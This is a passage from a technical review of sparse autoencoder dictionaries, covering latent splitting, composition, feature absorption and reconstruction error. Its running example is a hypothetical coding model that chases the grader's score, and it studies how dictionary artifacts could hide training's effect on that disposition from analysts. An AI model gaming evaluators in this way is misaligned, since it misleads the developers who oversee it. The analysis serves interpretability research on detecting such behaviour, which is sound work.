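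These lists are some evidence that the Einstein latent is only a combination of its meta-latents, but they don't prove it. Four of the six would fit Paul Ehrlich, the German Nobel laureate in medicine, equally well. On average, meta-latents leave almost 45% of the variance in a latent's direction unexplained, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in that remainder. The meta-latents also depend on the size the analyst chooses for the meta-SAE. They closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest ordinary counterparts made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The experiment therefore shows that latents in a large dictionary look like combinations of latents in a small one, but it doesn't show which of the two sets the network computes with.

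The Einstein latent fails as a unit of selection only if training can change its parts separately. Leask and colleagues studied two models whose weights stayed fixed, so their results don't show whether it can. They also acknowledge that they did not examine very large dictionaries.

### Finer categories, compositions and missing information

"Splitting" can refer to three different changes between a small dictionary and a large one, and they have different consequences for claims about training.

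The base64 latents are an example of finer categories. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a formal definition for this case. If θ is the set of inputs that activate the broad latent and θ₁, …, θᵣ are the sets for the narrow ones, then

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for j ≠ l

The narrow latents together activate on the inputs that the broad latent covered, with little overlap between them. No information is lost if an analyst can recombine them, but the dictionary may no longer have a latent for the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into commas, full stops and question marks even though the model's behaviour may depend on punctuation in general.

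When the small dictionary lacks the information, as with "make sure", it has no broad latent to split. Leask and colleagues mention another case from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

Compositions combine properties that the smaller dictionary represented with separate latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. A small dictionary might have six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Both dictionaries would reconstruct every input perfectly.

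The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine combined latents. If it counts active latents, it falls from 2 to 1 per input. An L1 penalty is also lower, as it was for the single diagonal atom in the example of the two analysts. This happens even when colour and shape are uncorrelated. The only drawback is a longer dictionary, since ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones, and a large dictionary has room for those. Adding latents may therefore take a dictionary further from the underlying features. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists composition as a problem separate from splitting, and notes that larger dictionaries make splitting worse.

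A lower loss doesn't help an analyst choose between dictionaries of different sizes. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

In the hypothetical coding model, the two properties might be the programming language (Python, Java or C) and the evaluator (unit tests, a human or a grading model). Suppose training makes the model respond more to grading models, whatever the language. A dictionary with separate latents for languages and evaluators would show one increase, in the grading-model latent. If each latent instead combined a language with an evaluator, the dictionary would show three smaller increases, in the latents for a grading model reading Python, Java and C. An analyst might then conclude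 that training had strengthened three specialised responses.

The cosine shortcut can misclassify combinations of existing directions as new information. A latent that combines two equally strong directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to meet the threshold used for GPT-2. With three such directions, the similarity falls to 0.58, and the latent would count as novel even though it adds nothing. The full stitching test would reveal the error, because the new latent would duplicate the three old ones and make the reconstruction worse. But some of the 657 latents without a counterpart may be combinations of this kind.

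### Probing for a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect splits using a concept that a program can label, such as "this token begins with L". They train a linear classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. Then they train an ordinary linear classifier on those k latents alone, a method called k-sparse probing. They score this classifier by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 when both are perfect. If adding another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as another piece of the split concept.

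In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the probe score for the letter L rose sharply when k, the number of latents the probe uses, went from one to two, while the score for N barely changed. The two L latents were number 7112, which fires on tokens that begin with lower-case l, and number 7657, which fires on tokens that begin with upper-case L. Across the Gemma dictionaries tested, splits were more common where fewer latents were active per token, which is consistent with the sparsity penalty encouraging them.

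Chanin and colleagues don't think such splits are necessarily a problem. Both L latents are easy to recognise, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the analyst's task. They were more worried about absorption, a separate fault in which a general latent fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Leask and colleagues also tried to predict known properties of text from a single latent, and larger dictionaries were not consistently better or worse for this across their eight datasets.

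The threshold of 0.03 was chosen by inspecting cases like the letter L, where F1 jumped by between 0.05 and 0.1. It limits how large a split the test can count. Suppose n latents each catch an equal share of the true cases and raise no false alarms. With k of them, F1 is 2k/(n + k). If n is 10, the last latent adds about 0.05, and the test counts all ten. If n is 20, the last latent adds less than 0.03, so the test stops before counting all twenty. The test also needs labels, which is a more serious limitation for studying motives. A program can check whether a token begins with L, but not whether a model is acting for the sake of the evaluator's score.

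### How splitting dilutes a change

Splitting can change an analyst's conclusion even when it loses no information. Suppose a grading latent fires on 10% of the tokens in a test corpus, and training raises its value on those tokens by 10. Its mean over the corpus then rises by 1.0. A larger dictionary divides the same contexts equally among ten latents, one for school exams, one for code review, and so on. Training raises each latent's value by 10 on just 1% of the tokens, so each mean rises by only 0.1.

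An analyst who reports every latent whose mean rose by more than 0.2 will report the grading latent with the small dictionary but nothing about grading with the large one. A latent for Python syntax that rose by 0.3 because the training tasks were in Python would be reported with both. The analyst using the large dictionary would then conclude that training taught the model about Python but changed nothing related to grading.

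Ranking latents by their rise on the tokens where they are active would avoid the dilution, because that rise is 10 in both dictionaries. But each estimate would then use only a tenth of the data, and rare latents whose values rose by chance would tend to fill the top of the list.

Adding up the ten grading latents works better than checking them one at a time. If chance moves each latent's mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, a rise of 0.1 is two standard deviations. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, about 750 would rise that much by chance, assuming the chance movements follow a bell curve. If the chance movements of the ten grading latents are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.16, so an analyst who already knows which ten to add can easily see the total rise of 1.0.

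Splitting may also lower scores computed from weights alone. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how each latent's decoder direction would steer the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. A latent passed one of their tests if, in at least one part of that layer, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten other latents. On average, 53.82% of latents passed in Gemma-2-9B, but only 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionaries were twice as large. Splitting is one of several explanations they propose for the difference. If two latents with decoder directions αx and (1 − α)x replace one latent with direction x, the first one's raw attention score is α times the original. In a simplified case with two targets, a lead of 4 in raw score gives the higher-scoring target 98% of the attention. Halving the lead to 2 reduces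 that to 88%, which would fail a 95% test.

Liu and Deng derived this effect but did not measure it, and their derivation leaves out normalisation. Their main method first rescales every decoder direction to a standard length, which would cancel α. Training with a sparsity penalty is also unlikely to keep two latents that fire together along the same line. The argument is more plausible if the latents point in somewhat different directions. It also concerns latents that divide a direction and fire at the same time, whereas the ten grading latents divide up contexts and fire at different times.

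### Families of latents

If adding up ten latents recovers the change, perhaps training selects the whole family as a unit. A defender of features could say that splitting reveals a real hierarchy in the network, as a more detailed map reveals a town's streets. Training would then strengthen the general concern with grading, and its ten varieties would rise with it.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives this defence some support. It examines whether splitting is evidence that networks don't encode hierarchies, and argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", because it assumes that activations are sparse sums of parts. Splitting is therefore what one would see if the hierarchy were real, but it is only weak evidence that the hierarchy is real. Makelov's example shows that a longer dictionary can achieve a lower loss even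 with random entries, so extra latents need not correspond to real subcategories.

Similarity is the obvious criterion for deciding which latents belong to a family, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Bricken and colleagues linked latents in different dictionaries when the similarity of their activations exceeded about 0.4, a value they picked partly to keep the diagram readable. Suppose a narrow latent's direction is the broad latent's direction plus a specific part that is perpendicular to it and 1.5 times as long. The similarity between the two directions is then 0.55, so the narrow latent is in the family under Leask's threshold for Gemma but not under the one for GPT-2.

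*A Geometric View* defines a family as several latents that tend to activate together. This definition would exclude the latents that a clean split produces, because they rarely activate together. For example, when a latent for tokens that begin with L splits into an upper-case and a lower-case latent, the two have little overlap because no token begins with both.

Even with an agreed cut-off, families can overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that the relation between dictionaries of different sizes was "more complex than a tree", because latents merged as well as split. A latent for a grading model reading Python belongs with the latents about grading models and with those about Python, so a rise in it would count toward both totals. Some newer dictionaries have a nested or tree-shaped structure built in, but the boundaries between families then come from the design and might not match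 those in the network.

Shi and colleagues call for a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles. For the ten grading latents, researchers could suppress each one in its own contexts and see whether the same behaviour disappears. They could also add the exam latent's direction during a code-review task and see whether it has the same effect as the code-review latent. If the ten are interchangeable, the division between them doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

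Researchers need a further test to find which latents training selects as a unit. They have to train the model and measure which latents move together. For example, they could reward answers that appeal to the grader on Python tasks only, then measure the latents for grading in Java and in school essays on text not used in training. Latents with overlapping encoders tend to rise together anyway, so researchers should compare the grading latents with latents outside the proposed family whose encoders overlap just as much with the Python latent's. If the grading latents rise more than the comparison latents, training is acting on something the grading latents share.

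That result might still hold for only one kind of training. Another run could reward appeals to the grader in Python and penalise them in Java. If the latents then moved in opposite directions, the family would have been a unit only because the first run's rewards did not distinguish between its members.

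## Features absorbed by more specific ones

When a latent splits cleanly, an analyst can recover what the broad latent would have shown by finding all the pieces and adding them up. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent stays in the dictionary and still seems to work. A latent for words that begin with S may fire on nearly all of them, and its strongest examples will all look right. But it stays at zero on a few of these words, and a narrower latent supplies the "starts with S" direction instead. Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption, argue that the sparsity penalty causes it whenever one underlying feature implies another.

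A general disposition with more specific forms might have the same structure. If so, its latent could be zero in exactly the contexts where training changed the disposition.

### Why sparsity leaves gaps

Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent of another, the child, if the child never occurs without the parent. The word "short" starts with S, so the feature "starts with S" is a parent of the feature "short". An SAE with a separate latent for each feature would need both latents active on this word. It needs only the "short" latent if that latent's decoder direction includes the "starts with S" direction, and the S latent can then stay off.

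They demonstrated this on artificial activations built from known features. The four features had orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space, and each had strength 1 whenever it was present. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time, and each of the other three 5% of the time. They then trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

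The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall frequency at 5%. In the new dictionary, latent 0 fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1, and the decoder direction of latent 1 was the sum of both features. The latents for features 2 and 3 were still perfect. So the SAE failed even though the activations met every assumption behind the method, each feature had a latent available, and there was no superposition.

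A short proof shows why this lowers the loss. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, at right angles and each of length 1. A number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

encoder rows: f₁ − δf₂ and f₂

decoder directions: f₁ and f₂ + δf₁

When only the parent is present, the latents have the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. When both are present, the latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

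(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty can distinguish these dictionaries. The L1 penalty is proportional to the expected sum of the latent values, which is

P(both)(2 − δ) + P(parent only)

This falls steadily as δ rises. With the frequencies from the artificial data, it goes from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption.

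Part of the saving comes from the child's decoder direction getting longer, which lets the latent contribute the same amount to the reconstruction with a smaller value. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. With that constraint, the latent values on the joint activation add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still decreases throughout, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it shows that absorption is an improvement but not that it is the best solution.

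Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a variant of the TopK SAE on twelve artificial features and found the same pattern. This design limits how many latents can be active, so leaving the parent latent off makes room for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues drew their language-model evidence from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it stays at zero on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear classifier (a probe) trained on the same activations correctly identifies its first letter.

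Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires in place of latent 6510. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe's "starts with S" direction is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

The researchers tested whether the model uses this contribution by giving it prompts that ask for a word's first letter and setting each latent to zero in turn. They measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the output. Removing latent 1085 lowered this measure by more than 6, while removing any other latent did not lower it by anything close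 to 0.5.

Latent 1085 might have affected the model's answer through something about the word "short" other than its first letter, so the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, which is good evidence that the answer depended on the part of the "starts with S" direction that the latent carries.

The behavioral selection model measures a pattern's influence by comparing a model's actions with and without the pattern, and absorption can make this measurement wrong. Latent 6510 is already at zero on "short", so removing it changes nothing. An analyst who treated that latent as the pattern "starts with S" would conclude that the pattern has no influence on how the model spells "short", when its influence is large.

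Editing a general latent can fail for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model give the wrong first letter for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual value. With the best dictionaries, this worked well on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce such uneven results, though they did not establish that it was the cause.

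### A change that the parent latent does not show

Suppose that in the hypothetical coding model p is the direction for acting for the evaluator's score, and c is the direction for a programming task with unit tests. The two are at right angles, each has length 1, and before further training the model always represents p when it represents c. A dictionary with complete absorption and decoder directions of length 1 would have

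encoder rows: p − c (parent) and √2·c (child)

decoder directions: p (parent) and (p + c)/√2 (child)

On an essay task the activation is p, and the parent latent has the value 1. On a programming task the activation is p + c, and the parent latent has the value 1 − 1 = 0. The child latent has the value √2 and contributes p + c, so the reconstruction is exact with only one latent active.

Now suppose developers penalise score-chasing on programming tasks, and training halves p on those tasks. The activation becomes 0.5p + c. The parent latent's input is now −0.5, so its ReLU still outputs zero. The child latent responds only to c, so it stays at 1.41. The reconstruction is therefore still p + c, and the entire change, of size 0.5, appears in the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

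| Activation on the programming task | Parent latent | Child latent | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + c (before training) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.5p + c | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1.5p + c | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0 |
| p + 0.5c | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

If training instead raises p to 1.5, the parent latent rises to 0.5 and a ReLU dictionary shows the full change. But a TopK dictionary that allows only one active latent keeps the child latent, which has the larger value, and drops the parent latent, so the increase also ends up in the residual.

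In the last row of the table, the parent latent rises from 0 to 0.5, even though training left p unchanged and only weakened the model's representation of the programming context. The parent latent in this dictionary measures how far p exceeds c, so an analyst who takes it as a measure of p would wrongly report that score-chasing grew stronger.

The parent latent is even more misleading if the change carries over to other tasks. Suppose training also halves p on essays, because the same weights produce it in both settings. The parent latent correctly falls from 1 to 0.5 on essays but stays at zero on programming tasks. An analyst relying on this latent would wrongly conclude that penalising score-chasing on programming tasks had reduced it on essays but not on programming tasks.

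Absorption in real dictionaries is probably less extreme. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent feature vary in their artificial data, the SAE learned only partial absorption. With the child feature at full strength, lowering the parent feature from 1.00 to 0.90 and then 0.75 lowered the parent latent from 0.22 to 0.12 and then 0.00, while the child latent stayed close to 1.27. A small reduction in the parent feature would therefore lower the parent latent by almost the same amount, but once the parent latent reached zero, further reductions would have no effect on it.

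### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues collected words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but for which none of the main latents for that letter activated. For each word, they estimated which latent affected the spelling most. They counted the word as a case of absorption if that latent's cosine similarity to the probe was above 0.025 and its effect exceeded the next latent's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

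They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and some they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token. The rates varied widely from letter to letter, with no obvious pattern across layers.

No dictionary matched the probe at any sparsity setting. With few active latents per token, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. With many active latents, they missed few of the right words but often fired on wrong ones. Chanin and colleagues also think their absorption rate is too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The measurement doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because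 by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, revised the measure to address these problems. They multiply each latent's value by the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe direction, which gives the latent's contribution to the feature. For each word, the absorption score is

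A / (A + M)

where M is the total contribution of the main latents and A is the total from other latents that contribute positively. The score is zero if the main latents already account for all of the feature in the activation. The final figure is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

In the score-chasing example before training, the score is 1 on a programming task, where M is 0 and A is 1, and 0 on an essay. The partly absorbed feature in the artificial data, whose parent latent was at 0.22, would score about 0.78 if the reconstruction is close to exact. The original measure would not count this case.

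The revised score works at every layer, but it no longer measures whether the model uses the absorbed direction. The default settings also require no minimum overlap between a latent and the probe, so latents that overlap with it by chance raise the score. A high score in *SAEBench* is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than the ablation result for "short".

Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. In six of the designs, absorption clearly worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, even though reconstruction generally improved. This complicates treating latents as units of selection, because the general latents in a larger dictionary fail to fire on more of the cases they should cover.

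### Merging into a shared direction

Some recent theory uses "absorption" for a different event, in which the specific features disappear into the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, all of which are kinds of fruit. Each member has the direction

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the shared fruit direction, rᵢ is specific to the member, and α sets how large the specific part is. All these component directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If k members are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions.

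A dictionary could give every member its own latent. The reconstruction is then perfect, and with a penalty of λ for each active latent the cost is λk. Or it could use a single latent for v, which pays the penalty once but loses all the specific parts, at a cost of α²k + λ. The single latent is the cheaper option when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

For example, if α² is 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 with two members present and 0.33 with four, because merging four members avoids more penalties.

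Merging would have the opposite effect on an analyst's report. If training strengthened only one member of a merged family, the shared latent would rise, and a specific change would look like a general one. The formula also does not account for a case like "short", where only one child is present. When k is 1, using the single shared latent does not reduce the penalty and still loses the specific part, so it never lowers the total loss. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their event from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured.

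Their evidence is strong for artificial data and more limited for language models. When they compared the two losses sample by sample, the transition fell within 15% of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings tried, and trained TopK SAEs came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16. On Pythia-160m, a small research model, Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a measure that compares how well latents match the direction of a whole family of nouns with how well they match the directions of its members. On held-out families, this measure gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers, both with the predicted sign. But adding a parent direction to the model's activations shifted its predictions toward the parent category by the same amount as adding a child direction, so the experiment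 doesn't identify a general latent as the unit that influences behaviour.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a proof, from a research agenda called MAIS, about the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. The proof covers only two features, one nested in the other, and assumes an ideal encoder. It shows that the best dictionary then has one direction for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, the same two decoder directions as in the score-chasing example.

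Plascencia tested whether trained SAEs reach a solution of this kind when there are many features. He packed 256 random feature directions into 64 dimensions, with up to about eight features present at a time, and varied the share of features in parent–child pairs. None of the 200 trained SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met his definition of a merged pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference. He trained another 3,300 SAEs with a faster, more common method, and none of them recovered all the features or contained a merged pair.

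These results show a more basic problem than absorption, since a dictionary can reconstruct its data almost perfectly while hardly any of its latents match an underlying feature. They don't show that absorption is rare in language models, where Chanin and colleagues observed it directly. Plascencia used a plain L1 design on very crowded activations and defined a merge strictly. Increasing the number of parent–child pairs also made the child features much rarer, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of nesting.

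### Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups, from a small first group up to the whole dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups.

In the score-chasing example, suppose the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent is added later. If the parent latent stays at zero on p + c, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires with the value 1, the error is 1. Keeping the parent latent at zero now increases the reconstruction error, and training has to balance that increase against the gain in sparsity.

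Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs at the usual levels of sparsity, between 40 and 200 active latents per token. They reported a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical designs on their clearest tests, including absorption. Absorption in Matryoshka SAEs also worsened only slightly as the dictionary grew. However, these SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately, and four of the other designs did better with fewer than 100 active latents. Above 200 active latents, the Matryoshka design often lost its advantage on the other tests.

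Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that a Matryoshka SAE could have fewer gaps in its general latents but lose specific features at a lower penalty. If the first group always supplies the shared direction v, each specific part is worth a latent only when its benefit, α², exceeds the penalty λ. The penalty above which the specific parts are lost therefore drops from α²k/(k − 1) to α², or from 0.5 to 0.25 when α² is 0.25 and two members are present. This argument depends on assumptions about what the first group learns. Lower absorption scores don't contradict it, because they measure gaps in the general latents.

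The protection also works only between groups. If a parent and its child enter at the same stage, no term in the loss requires the parent latent to represent the child's cases without the child latent. This could matter for motives, because the loss gives little weight to rare behaviours. A rarely expressed disposition might enter only at a late stage, along with its special cases, and so benefit little from the design.

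*Tree SAE* takes a stricter approach, letting a child latent fire only if its assigned parent is also active. This rules out complete absorption within a pair, because a parent at zero switches off the child too. In dictionaries of about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 Small, *Tree SAE* reports absorption about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs and lower than in TopK SAEs, with better reconstruction than either. At a smaller dictionary size, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs.

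The tree's main drawback is that it produces many dead latents, which never fire, because its rigid structure can assign them to parents that are seldom active. Partial absorption also remains possible, since the rule only requires the parent latent to be above zero. A parent latent can also fire weakly on unrelated words. In one Tree SAE, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". An analyst comparing such a latent before and after training would have to decide whether a small value meant anything, whereas with an ordinary SAE the analyst has to decide what a zero means.

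### From spelling to dispositions

The proof of absorption does not depend on letters, and Karvonen and colleagues expect the same problem wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "India" implies "Asia". A score-chasing feature would be at risk of absorption if the model represented score-chasing along a single direction and that direction were always active on programming tasks with tests.

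Both conditions are uncertain, and the features are probably less tightly linked than in spelling. "Short" always begins with S, but a model can work on a tested program without trying to maximize the score. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial examples, the parent was present in 95% of the cases where the child was. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. The gap was much larger when the child never occurred without the parent, so a disposition that only sometimes accompanies a context may be absorbed only slightly there.

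However, if reinforcement learning rewards score-chasing on programming tasks until it is present in nearly all of them, an SAE trained on the new model's activations is more likely to absorb it. The SAE's general score-chasing latent might then stop firing on programming tasks because the disposition had become universal there. Keeping the original SAE avoids this problem but leaves any gaps it already had.

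Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where missed activations would be especially serious, but they tested spelling, where correct labels are easy to get. Zhang and colleagues tested families of nouns. Karvonen and colleagues came somewhat closer to behaviour with a test based on people's biographies. They took a classifier that was supposed to predict profession but also relied on gender, removed a fixed number of gender-related latents, and checked whether the classifier got better at identifying professions. For most SAE designs, this worked less well as the dictionary grew, but for Matryoshka SAEs it generally worked better.

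Gender bias is a more relevant subject than first letters, but the gender bias test measures absorption only indirectly. Removing a few latents can fail because other latents have absorbed the gender direction or because the gender latent has split into many, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest both explanations. Hierarchical designs had an advantage on this test in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M, which they attribute to weaker representations of such concepts in small models. The spelling results are good evidence that absorption affects real dictionaries, but they don't provide a rate that applies to a motive.

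A probe avoids the problem when a concept has labelled examples. In the score-chasing example, the output of a probe for p would fall from 1 to 0.5 when training halved the disposition. But to train that probe, researchers would need examples in which they already knew whether the model was acting for the score.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that an asymmetry between encoder and decoder might reveal absorption without labels, although it can have other causes. In the example, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the parent's encoder row has a dot product of zero with the child's decoder direction. An analyst who noticed this could add the child latent's contribution along p to the parent latent's value. On the original programming task, this gives the correct value, 0 + 1 = 1. After training has halved p, it still gives 1 because neither latent has changed, and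 the analyst would have to look for the missing 0.5 in the residual.

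## What the dictionary leaves unexplained

In the last example, training halved a model's score-chasing on programming tasks, and absorption put the whole change into the residual. Residuals also arise because dictionaries lack latents for many things that a model clearly represents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic, whose researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

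A set of units of selection has to cover whatever affects behaviour, so an analyst needs to know how much a dictionary leaves out and whether the omitted part affects behaviour.

### Explained variance and next-token loss

Researchers usually measure the residual by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over tokens. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always returns the average activation. A dictionary that "explains 99% of the variance" has an FVU of 0.01.

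A second measure uses the language model itself. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record how much worse it predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call this increase in loss the splice cost. Many papers convert it to a percentage, the loss recovered:

1 − (loss with x̂ − loss with x) / (loss with zeros − loss with x)

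Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 10 with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is then 97.5%. Almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more informative test, in which OpenAI researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 and its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

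Even a very low FVU doesn't show that a dictionary captures everything that matters for behaviour. Suppose the activations at some layer have a total variance of 100, of which one direction carries 0.5. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance leaves 1 unexplained, so it can miss this direction entirely. Now suppose later layers score an action by weighting this direction by 20 and another direction, with a variance of 50, by 1. The low-variance direction then contributes 20² × 0.5 = 200 to the variance of the score, and the other contributes 50.

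The increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations takes those weights into account, because the reconstruction passes through the model's own later layers. But this increase is an average over ordinary text. If losing a direction raised the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0002. A direction for score-chasing could easily matter this rarely, because most text doesn't involve a grader.

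### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a direction u that is orthogonal to everything it reconstructs. The resulting error is (u · x)u, a linear function of the activation x. If the dictionary has the right latent but the encoder gives it the wrong value, the error depends on thresholds and on which other latents are active, so a linear function will mostly fail to predict it.

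They therefore fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

Bx is the *linear error*, and the remainder is the *nonlinear error*. They split the error this way for dictionaries from Gemma Scope and a similar collection, Llama Scope, fitting B on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and testing it on the rest.

The linear part, Bx, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. The size of the error was more predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. The cosine similarity between Bx and x was only about 0.5. It would be close to 1 if the linear part came from shrinkage, a tendency of SAEs to return reconstructions that are too short.

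With the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if larger dictionaries fill in missing directions. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, across dictionaries from thousands of latents to about a million, and fell slightly in some other layers. Allowing more latents to be active at once also lowered the nonlinear error, but this reduces the sparsity that makes a dictionary readable.

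This makes it less likely that larger dictionaries will eliminate the error. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend for Gemma 2 9B, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so even an enormous dictionary would leave some linear and some nonlinear error. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Even without a floor, the error can fall slowly. The last doubling of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries cut it by only about 6%. At that rate, halving it would take about 300 million latents, for a model whose activations have 768 entries. Splitting and absorption also generally get worse as dictionaries grow.

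It is less clear what the nonlinear error consists of. It might be the SAE's mistakes, or it might reflect something in the model that is not a sparse sum of directions. Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, treating an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations and adding noise in known places. Noise in the activations showed up mainly as linear error and noise in the SAE's output mainly as nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear part is mostly mistakes. However, the method worked less well on sums of random directions. If the nonlinear error does consist of mistakes, a better encoder alone doesn't seem to fix them, because a stronger search for the best latents with the same decoder lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

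Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. For this reason, researchers who trace circuits through dictionaries include the error as an explicit term.

### One direction that dominates the score

FVU can also be misleading because, in many language models, a handful of activation entries take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations depend little on the text's content, and they make other tokens attend to the tokens that carry them. Delisle and Tan measured their effect in ten models and found that a single direction, the first principal component, carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They call the variance in all other directions *content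 variance*.

If w₁ is the first component's share of the variance, the total FVU is a weighted average:

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_first + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

The dictionaries reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

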